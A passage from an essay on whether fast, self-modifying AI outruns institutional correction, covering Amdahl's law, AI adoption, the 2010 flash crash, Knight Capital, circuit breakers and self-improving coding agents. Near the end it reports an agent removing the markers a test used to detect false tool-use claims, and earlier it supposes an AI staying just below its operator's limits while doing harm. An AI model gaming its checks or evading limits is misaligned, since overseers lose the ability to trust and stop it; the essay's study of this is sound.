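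Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. If so, the agents were about 33 times as fast in elapsed time, and the job took about a hundredth as much of engineers' time. Elapsed time is the figure that matters for correction. Both ratios depend on an Anthropic employee's guess about a job nobody did by hand. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. His check confirms that the port is in use, but it doesn't show how long people would have needed to write it.

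The task also suited the agents unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and computers could check the result against more than a million test conditions without human help. Few jobs in medicine, law or politics have such a complete definition of success. Even so, 19 known errors got past the tests, and Sumner was not confident enough to release the new version when he merged it on 14 May. Claude Code began using it on 17 June, and that 34-day gap was three times as long as the port took.

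### A fast system seen from outside

Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night, for 11 days to keep up with the million lines as they arrived. Instead he read a lot of the code, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real mistakes, and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the main run, agents that shared a directory began interfering with one another's work, and he had the instructions rewritten to forbid the commands that caused it. He could do this because the agents were under his control and their mistakes had not yet reached any user.

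Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers a much more extreme case, a whole society of software minds living in a simulated world. If more computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change unless they can observe the real world, which would appear to slow down. People outside would see the simulated society speed up. For a while they could record what happened and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Eventually their recording equipment could not keep up. Hutter uses the case to separate speed from intelligence, and concludes that an explosion in speed need not be an explosion in intelligence.

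If an AI system produces records a hundred times as fast as one auditor can read them, the auditor needs a hundred days to read one day's records. A hundred auditors could keep up with the volume, but each suspicious record would still have to wait for a person to think about it.

Hutter's point about the insiders also matters for the reply from speed and self-redesign, because a society that speeds up as a whole is no harder for its own members to govern. If regulators, courts and the firms they oversee all became a hundred times faster together, their relations would stay much as they are. Premise 4 therefore depends on AI systems being faster than whoever corrects them, and one response is to give the correctors fast AI as well. How much that would help depends on how much of their work is thinking.

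### Amdahl's law

Hutter observes that an agent that speeds up in an unchanged world has more time to think but receives less information per hour of its own thinking. Its decisions are better reasoned but less well informed, and at some point it has to wait for new information from the world.

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made an argument about this kind of waiting, which engineers now write as a formula. Suppose a task takes one unit of time, a share p of which is thinking. If thinking becomes s times as fast, that part takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole task therefore becomes faster by a factor of

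S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the task that is thinking (p) | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 10,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

If thinking becomes a hundred times as fast, a task that is half thinking finishes only about twice as soon, and even infinitely fast thinking would make it barely faster than that. The maximum speedup is 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the work that is thinking, so the share that isn't thinking matters most.

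Amdahl was writing about extra processors, but the formula applies equally well to extra staff if p is the share of a job that people can divide among themselves. A thousand people finish a job that is 90 percent divisible about ten times as fast as one person, which illustrates Miles's point.

The formula also provides a check on the Bun estimate. A job can be done 33 times as fast only if at least 97 percent of the original time went on steps that the agents could speed up. That is believable for translating code, where people would have spent most of the year reading, writing and debugging, but not for building a bridge.

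Courts and agencies face the same limit. If 30 percent of a four-year rulemaking were mandatory waiting, such as the public comment period, AI assistance could not shorten the process to less than about 14 months. For a harm that doubles every four months, the simple model of delayed correction gave a limit of just under six months, so the rulemaking would still be far too slow. To respond faster, a government would have to change the procedure.

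Amdahl's formula assumes that the make-up of a task is fixed, but people can often reorganise a task to avoid the slow steps. Bun's tests on Linux, for example, ran in 60 parts at once. An engineer with cheap computing power can replace some physical tests with simulations. But a doctor who wants to know whether a drug is safe over five years still has to find out what happens to patients over that time, unless some earlier sign reliably predicts it.

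### Speed limits on adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the slow steps will determine how quickly AI has effects, because new methods have effects only after companies turn them into products and people learn to use them. In slides for a talk, Narayanan lists obstacles at every stage, including researchers who concentrate on the same ideas, products that are capable but unreliable, and the time it takes to change organisations, laws and norms. He compares AI to the electrification of factories and expects its transformative effects to take decades.

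Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that the limits on AI's impact would hold even if research on AI methods became arbitrarily fast. Two of their examples concern testing. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when its maker tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but took more than two decades because safety limited how many cars could go on the road at each stage.

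The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that the case for slow adoption relies on the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cites a survey which found that 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool. It also expects the most important early users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and can use a new model as soon as they have it.

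This dispute is partly about what to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. This is good evidence that the economy as a whole changes slowly. It is weaker evidence about how much harm a single system could do, because one reckless user may be enough to cause that harm. For that question, the AI Futures Project seems right to look at the fastest adopters.

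Its answer to the self-driving example is weaker. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving has taken decades because AI uses data inefficiently, and nobody has shown that this must continue. That may be right, but proving that a car drives safely is a different task from learning to drive safely. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road, so to show with 95 percent confidence that a new car is no worse, its maker would need about 240 million miles without a death. A machine that learned faster would still need those miles, or other evidence that regulators trusted.

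A developer who does not care about proof can skip this step, and so can a criminal. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals can skip it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They explain that slow adoption supports their view of jobs, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their view of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

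A system that pursued harmful goals of its own might be able to act from inside the company that built it, before any customer adopted it. The agents in several incidents of 2026 were running inside the companies that built them. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat risk as coming mainly from deployment, but limits on adoption give much less protection if harm can start before a product reaches the market.

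### Which harms have to wait

Amdahl's formula also applies to harmful projects. AI can greatly speed up a harm only if most of the steps leading to it happen in software.

| Harm | Steps that software can take at its own speed | Steps that wait for people or materials |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer networks | Finding flaws, writing attack code, copying or deleting data | Few, unless the target is offline |
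| Fraud | Writing to victims, moving money between accounts | Victims have to respond, and some payments take days to clear |
| Political manipulation | Writing and sending messages | People have to read them and change their minds |
| A biological attack | Searching the literature, planning | Getting materials, using specialised equipment, acquiring practical skill |
| Building weapons or factories | Design, ordering parts | Mining, manufacture, transport, construction |

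The entries for biology are based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, in which Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker needs more than information. AI could cut the planning time to almost nothing, but months of laboratory work would remain. The AI Futures Project agrees that AI faces more obstacles in factories and robotics than in office work, but doesn't expect them to hold AI back for long.

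Physical steps also give other people chances to intervene. A company that makes DNA to order can screen its orders, and a supplier can refuse to ship a dangerous material. An AI system could hire people or place orders online, but the work would then go at human speed, and anyone involved might become suspicious. Better screening works equally well no matter how fast the planner thinks.

Political manipulation shows that a harm can be easy to automate and still not occur. On their AI as Normal Technology website, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections soon, and that this has not happened. Models can write millions of messages in a day, but voters have limited attention and change their minds slowly, if at all.

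Attacks on computers have the fewest slow steps, and they reached machine speed long before modern AI. In January 2003 a self-copying program, the Slammer worm, spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. At first the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Under the simple model of delayed correction, a measured response would have had to arrive within about 12 seconds, which is too little time for any government or company to convene a meeting.

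Slammer disrupted cash machines and airline bookings but did the world no lasting damage, partly because it could only copy itself. An AI agent might also choose its targets, look for new flaws and change its method when a defence blocked it. Defenders can use these abilities too. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have for years found software flaws faster than people can, and that defenders benefited greatly because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. They also admit that, for a time, teenagers could knock major websites offline. Schools, hospitals and small public agencies are still poorly defended.

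Recovery can also take far longer than the attack. Software can delete a hospital's records in minutes, while the staff may need weeks to restore them, and a command that damages a machine takes effect long before anyone can deliver a replacement. Most of the useful work against such harm therefore has to happen before the attack. Six months before the Slammer worm appeared, Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw the worm exploited, and machines that had it installed were protected however fast the worm spread.

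## Automated trading: institutions that already act at machine speed

Stock markets are institutions with members, rules and regulators, but computers make most of their moment-to-moment decisions. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) puts algorithms' share of US stock trading at 92 percent in 2019. The fastest programs react in a small fraction of a second, so premise 1, that institutions react at human speed, is false for this part of the economy. If speed alone put a system beyond correction, people should have lost control of markets years ago. They have lost it briefly a few times, and regulators have reconstructed two of those episodes almost to the second.

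### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell to about 9 percent below its previous close. Part of the fall was sudden, and the index recovered most of that part within about twenty minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share trading, traced the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades only on the Chicago exchange CME.

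| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | With prices already falling on worries about European debt, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed traders that had bought some of the contracts begin to sell them, and the price falls about 3 percent in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed traders buy and resell more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
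| 2:45:28 | CME's software stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares trade at one cent, others at $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company's program was set to sell contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Such a rule works well when high volume means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, high-speed traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding buyers, so the program sold faster. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to complete a sale of the same size. The program can't be the whole explanation, because it sold over half of its contracts after the pause, while the price was recovering.

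From 2:41 the price fell by about 0.75 percent a minute, but in the last 15 seconds it fell at a rate of nearly 7 percent a minute. Anyone who noticed the change and telephoned the exchange would have been too late. CME's software stopped the fall by pausing the market. Many investors leave *stop-loss orders*, which sell automatically if the price drops to a chosen level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. The software pauses the market when it calculates, before the trades happen, that a chain of these orders would push the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011).

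A person can barely read a screen and type an order in five seconds, so many of the new orders probably came from programs too. People had contributed earlier by writing the rule.

In slides for a meeting that month, the SEC (2010) dated the start of the rebound to this pause. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The market also stayed fragile. According to FIA, a futures industry association, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders than before were waiting at nearby prices.

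The pause also did not stop trading in individual shares, which trade on many exchanges at once. The New York Stock Exchange slowed automatic trading in falling shares so that people could step in, but other exchanges carried on. Many firms had switched off their trading programs because the prices looked wrong, and the remaining orders included placeholders at absurd prices that nobody had expected to be filled. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, had cost about $40 and briefly traded at one cent. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

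The human response took much longer. The two agencies published preliminary findings after 12 days, and Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking*, praised their staffs for working so quickly. The full report took almost five months. In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, American prosecutors announced charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. They accused him of *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders about demand by placing large orders and cancelling them before they execute. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020. The 2010 report does not mention him, and people still dispute how much he contributed to the crash, partly because he had switched off his main spoofing program about five minutes before the pause.

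CME's software needed none of this information. It skipped attribution, which is often the slowest step of a correction cycle. In automated markets, attribution may never be completed. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* describes how interactions among algorithms make it hard to isolate any one firm's part in a crash. After a similar crash in US government bonds in October 2014, official investigators found no single clear cause.

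### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. On 1 August 2012, its software made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute. In its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC traced the loss to an incomplete software update.

Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. A technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The function had counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. When orders with the switch on reached the eighth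 server, it kept sending new orders to the market because the function no longer registered that an order had been filled. Knight made four million trades from 212 customer orders.

Staff could have noticed the problem before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the old function, but Knight hadn't intended such messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior employees saw unwanted shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders.

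People detected the harm almost at once, but they left the system running while they looked for its cause. Their first theory was wrong, and it led them to remove the new code from the seven healthy servers. This activated the old function there as well and made the losses grow faster. Knight would have lost much less money if it had disconnected everything first and investigated afterwards, and the SEC faulted it for having no clear guidance on when to do so.

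A suitable SEC rule had been in force since July 2011, requiring brokers to have automatic controls against erroneous orders and against trading beyond a set amount of capital. Knight's compliance staff had judged the firm's controls adequate after a review that mainly listed them. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and it fixed only that fault. The Los Angeles Times, in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), reported the penalty, which came more than 14 months after the later error and equalled less than 3 percent of the resulting loss. By then the error had nearly bankrupted Knight, and the firm had merged with a competitor.

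### Crashes shorter than a second

Most sudden price movements are far smaller than the flash crash. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for events too brief for people to influence. They counted an event if the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, or about 15 per trading day according to Laly's *HFTs and Flash Events* (2019).

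An earlier version of the study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), compares these durations with human limits. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice something and react. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a *power law*, a pattern common in market data in which large movements are rarer than small ones by a regular proportion. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, the pattern broke down. They concluded that the market behaves differently below about a second, when it enters an "all-machine phase".

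In the model, each trader looks at the last *m* price movements, which allows 2^(m+1) substantially different strategies. Fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are only 16 strategies, so a hundred programs would average about six per strategy. Programs with the same strategy buy or sell together. When strategies are this crowded, price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, rather than to the square root of that number as they do when strategies are uncrowded.

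However, the data consist of prices and do not identify who traded. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible and that choosing between them may require knowing who made each trade. One alternative is a single large order. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that about 60 percent of 5,529 similar events in 2007 and 2008 contained a single order that moved the quoted price by at least half a percent. A person can place one large order, so these events don't require programs reacting to each other. This evidence is less precise because the data recorded times only to the nearest second, but it weakens the inference that a short event involved only machines.

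Henrichs and colleagues applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded shares and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, when investors who had bet against certain shares were rushing to buy them back, and nearly all of that day's events were in American Airlines shares. The common factor was a shortage of waiting orders, which can arise whether people or programs cancel the orders.

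None of these studies shows that sub-second events do much damage. The events usually affect one share at a time, and *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* notes that many traders have stopped tracking them because they are so frequent. They are far too fast for people to correct, but some may not need correction. About a quarter of those that Braun and colleagues studied had almost reversed after a single trade, though about 30 percent had barely recovered even after dozens of trades.

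### How halts and price bands work

After the flash crash, American regulators introduced halts for individual shares, and in 2013 they began replacing them with *price bands*. Each band is centered on the share's average price over the past five minutes. It normally extends 5 percent either way for large companies and 10 percent for most others, and is wider for very cheap shares. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, no exchange may trade them below $95 or above $105.

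If the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to the bottom of the band, traders have 15 seconds to fill or withdraw the orders there. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share halts trading in it on every exchange for five minutes. The same rule applies at the top of the band. Only the listing exchange may restart trading, through an auction that matches the accumulated orders at one price. It can extend the halt if the orders are still badly out of balance.

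A separate rule covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it again, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The first two halts do not apply near the end of the day. Computers measure the fall and stop the trading, which gives people at least 15 minutes to find out what is happening, compared with CME's five seconds.

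Halts can also make a fall worse, because traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) models the effect and finds that as a halt gets closer, prices can become more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it.

Trading halts seem to have hastened selling in China in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 percent fall in share prices and an end to the day's trading after a 7 percent fall. Prices hit both limits on the first day. Three days later they did so again, within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the system. The two limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell immediately.

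The American experience is more encouraging. The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market's fall did not reach 13 percent on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and found no magnet effect. But its members had helped run the system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts.

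Price bands have caused more problems. On 24 August 2015 they triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to value funds because trading in their holdings kept stopping and restarting at different times. In June 2024, a faulty update at the service that publishes the bands led to halts in dozens of shares. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, which cost over $600,000 each, appeared to lose more than 99 percent of their value, and the New York Stock Exchange later cancelled the mistaken trades. Safeguards that work at machine speed can also fail that quickly, so people need a way to reverse their effects.

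### Which of these conditions hold for AI

An exchange can stop trading automatically because it can monitor a number, but even in markets the choice of number matters. A halt triggered by price moves would have missed most of Knight's mistake, since Knight dominated trading and helped move the price by more than 10 percent in only 37 of the 154 shares involved. A limit on the firm's total position would have caught it within minutes.

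Some uses of AI can be limited by a single number. A company that lets an AI system buy supplies can cap the system's spending and have the bank refuse payments beyond the cap. For a general-purpose system that writes software, answers medical questions and negotiates contracts, no single measurement rises reliably with harm. Operators can count requests, failed commands or connections to unfamiliar computers, but a harmful action may look normal by all of these measures.

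Stopping everything is also easier when few organisations have to act. CME could halt the E-Mini by itself, but halting shares required rules that bound every exchange. The most capable commercial AI models run mainly in data centres that their developers or a few cloud companies control, and those companies can cut off access. Nobody can do this for a model that people have already downloaded and run on their own machines. Switching off a model that hospitals and power companies depend on could also do harm, whereas a five-minute halt in one share inconveniences a few traders. The model's operator might therefore hesitate, as Knight's staff did.

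Exchanges can undo trades because they have a record of every buyer, seller and price, and because in 2010 money and shares did not change hands until three days after a trade. They use this power sparingly. After Knight's error, they cancelled trades in only six companies' shares, and Knight bore the rest of the loss. People can similarly restore a file an AI system has deleted, if they have a backup, or recover some mistaken payments, but they cannot make a stolen secret private again or reverse an injury.

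The magnet effect occurs when traders know where a limit is and act before the price reaches it. An AI system that could recognise its operator's limits might also act on that knowledge, staying just below each limit while doing harm that none of them covered. The trading programs in these cases were not trying to avoid being stopped, so the record of market halts provides little evidence about systems that would try.

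For institutions, the history of automated trading is evidence against the simplest form of premise 3. Much market activity happens faster than people can react, but markets have stayed correctable because people gave exchanges the means to stop trading just as quickly. Knight had no such means at the point where its orders were sent to the market, and its losses grew until its staff stopped the orders.

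## What institutions and AI systems can change about themselves

Knight Capital's trading software acted far faster than the people who ran it, but only they could change its code, so automated trading of this kind is evidence about speed without self-redesign. According to premise 2, institutions cannot rewrite their members' cognition, and according to premise 4, advanced AI can change its own thinking processes. How true these claims are in 2026 depends on the part of the institution or AI system being considered.

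### Six layers

An institution has goals and rules, an authority structure, procedures, tools, members, and the processes in its members' brains. AI systems have rough counterparts to all six. Today's systems consist of a *model*, whose abilities lie in its parameters (or *weights*), and ordinary software around it, called a *scaffold*. The scaffold holds the model's written instructions, or *prompts*, along with its tools and any rules for passing work between copies of the model.

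| Layer | In an institution | In an AI system of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and rules | Owners, legislators or voters change them over months or decades, then judge the change by results, elections and lawsuits | Developers and users change written instructions in minutes. Developers train in deeper tendencies over weeks and test them on sample tasks |
| Structure | Managers or legislators reorganise over a year or more and watch later performance | Developers, users or the system itself divide work differently among agents in minutes and compare scores |
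| Procedures | Managers and staff change them in weeks or months and watch output, errors and cost | Some systems rewrite their own prompts and code in hours and rerun a set of tasks |
| Tools | Managers buy or commission them in weeks or years, often after a trial | The system writes a small program in minutes and runs it |
| Members | Managers hire, train and dismiss people over months, often with a probation period | An operator starts more copies in seconds, or switches to another model after comparing the two |
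| Basic processes of thought | Nobody can redesign them. Schooling and nutrition shift them over a generation, and exams and population studies measure the effect | Developers retrain weights in days or months, or design a successor, and test it before release |

The times in the table are approximate. In the first five rows, the AI system changes much the same kinds of things as the institution, but faster. The last row differs in kind because developers can do something to a model that no manager can do to an employee. At present, developers make this change with at most some help from the model.

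Software changes are also easier to undo. An operator who kept a copy of last week's model can restore it, but a company that dismissed its engineers can't get the same department back just by reversing the decision.

### Changing the rules and learning from experience

Some institutions can change even the rules for changing rules. Under Article V of the US Constitution, two thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states must ratify it. Article V can itself be amended, except that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The fastest of the 27 amendments to be ratified, which lowered the voting age to 18, took 100 days in 1971, and the slowest, on congressional pay, took 202 years. Institutions can also deliberately limit their power to change themselves. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amending some provisions,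 such as its protection of human dignity.

Testing a change to a country's laws is slow because nobody can rerun the same years without the change to compare the results. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in January 1920 and did not repeal the ban until December 1933, almost fourteen years later.

Companies often change their procedures. The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished *single-loop learning*, in which an organisation corrects errors within its existing goals and assumptions, from *double-loop learning*, in which it changes the goals and assumptions themselves. Factory managers who adjust a machine after finding defects are engaged in single-loop learning. If they ask why the factory makes that product at all, they have begun double-loop learning.

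Learning of the first kind can achieve a lot without any other change to people's brains. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in large Indian textile plants. Consultants spent five months teaching staff at some plants to record defects, track stocks and maintain machines. Productivity in those plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, compared with plants that received only a short diagnosis.

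### Why reorganisation is slow and risky

Organisations rarely remake themselves, even though better procedures bring large benefits. Michael Hannan and John Freeman, sociologists who studied organisations much as biologists study populations, offered an explanation in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). They argued that customers, investors and courts favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. This requires a fairly stable structure, which organisations get from routines and settled roles, but the routines also make them hard to change. Organisations without such routines tend to fail young, so most survivors are rigid, even if their managers are capable and hard-working.

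Hannan and Freeman defined an organisation's structure as inert if the organisation reorganises much more slowly than its surroundings change. A firm that needs three years to reorganise is flexible in a market that changes every thirty years and inert in one that changes every year.

They also distinguished an organisation's core, which is its stated mission, form of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy, from its periphery. When managers change the core, staff have to give up old routines before the new ones work, and performance suffers in between. New organisations fail more often than old ones, and a core change puts an old organisation back in the position of a new one. The risk of failure grows the longer the reorganisation lasts, and it lasts longest in complex organisations, where a change in one department forces changes in others.

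Later evidence suggests that major change tends to raise an organization's risk of failure, but not always. In *Resetting the Clock* (1993), Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett studied about a thousand Finnish newspapers and found that major changes raised a newspaper's risk of closing, though the extra risk faded with time. Heather Haveman studied Californian savings banks during a period of upheaval and found in 1992 that change could improve both profits and survival when it built on a bank's existing skills.

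This kind of inertia gives the reply some support that doesn't depend on brains. Even when an institution is free to redesign itself, the process is slow and may destroy the institution, and rivals and regulators can usually see the changes happening.

### Brains that stay the same

On Arbital, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that a corporation cannot improve most of the basic algorithms it runs on, because its intelligence consists almost entirely of people. He adds that companies show little interest in trying. Very few have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the answers would embarrass overconfident managers. He thinks companies that do attempt something like cognitive self-improvement tend to end up with more bureaucracy.

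An institution can choose its most capable person and support them well, but it can't build a better brain than that person's. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have searched its staff for the best Go player, but it would probably not have played far above that person's level. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

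Institutions have sometimes improved how their members' brains work. In 1924 American salt makers began adding iodine to table salt because iodine deficiency causes goitre. The deficiency also harms the brain before birth, and James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (2017) that iodized salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. But the iodine worked by preventing damage, and the children who benefited did not start work for well over a decade.

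The economist Robin Hanson thinks the fixed layer matters much less than Yudkowsky does. In their 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson pointed out that people use tools to improve other tools, and that economies are full of loops in which, for example, better machine tools make better computers, which engineers use to design better machine tools. He imagined a company, UberTool, that claimed its tools were so good at improving one another that it would soon outgrow the rest of the world, and he asked what evidence would persuade an investor. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose California laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s and explicitly aimed to use its tools to build better tools. Engelbart's ideas spread widely, but they did not give his laboratory the kind of dominance UberTool expected.

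Yudkowsky replied in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (2008) that Engelbart's tools did only a small part of the laboratory's thinking and did not change the brains that did the rest, so the laboratory's improvements to itself never became self-sustaining.

A good deal of history supports Hanson's view. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years since industry took over. Brains changed little between the last two periods, so most of the improvement in how people improve things must have come from institutions, tools and accumulated knowledge. This is evidence against the view that a system must redesign its own mind to become better at improving itself. Such redesign could still matter where it was possible, and a doubling time of 15 years gives courts and regulators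 far more time to respond than they would have in many of the AI scenarios people worry about.

### AI systems that edit their own scaffolds

AI systems already rewrite their own procedures and tools. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the *Gödel machine*, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test.

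The system started with one programming agent, which combined a commercial model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature for itself and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. The system adds it to the archive if it can still edit code and discards it otherwise.

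After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best agent had scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full set. The SWE-bench score may also be somewhat inflated, because it comes from tasks used in the search.

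The agents gave themselves more precise editing commands, made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, and took account of earlier mistakes. In an institution, these would count as tools and procedures. The model's weights stayed frozen, and the improvements carried over when Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent scored 19.0 percent and the evolved one scored 59.5 percent.

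In one comparison, progress soon tapered off when only the original agent made modifications and the improved agents never did. The better agents were apparently also better at making improvements, though that doesn't mean such gains compound for long.

Hannan and Freeman's theory helps to explain why software can experiment so freely. A firm that reorganised 80 times in two weeks would lose customers, but the system kept its older versions in an archive, so each failure used only some computing time. Some of the agents it produced were worse than their parents, and some could no longer edit code at all. Even the line that led to the best agent got worse in rounds 4 and 56, and improved afterwards each time.

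The system could not change how it chose parents or kept its archive, like a legislature that can pass laws but not change the procedure for passing them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes further variants, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task.

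A test is only useful if the system cannot tamper with it. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that took part in the Darwin Gödel Machine project, described a side experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent removed the markers that the test used to detect false claims, so it scored well without solving the problem. The researchers found out because they could read a record of every change to the code.

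### Retraining, successors and chips

Changes to a model's weights are much harder to interpret than changes to an agent's scaffold code. A programmer can read a line that an agent has edited in its scaffold, but retraining a model slightly changes billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them what the model will now do. Developers have to test the new model's behaviour instead, and a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include.

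Retraining also takes a lot of time and computing power. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code to produce a new model, but left this for later because of the computing power it would need and the complexity it would add. Small adjustments to a model's weights can take hours, while training a leading model from scratch takes months and thousands of chips. Models help with this work by writing training code, producing data and running experiments, usually toward goals that people have set.

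Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is an example of an AI system that improves the hardware and software its successors depend on. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of candidate programs for solving a given problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, normally supplied by the user, scores the results. The cycle then repeats. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses that include scheduling work in data centres, speeding up matrix multiplication and designing circuits.

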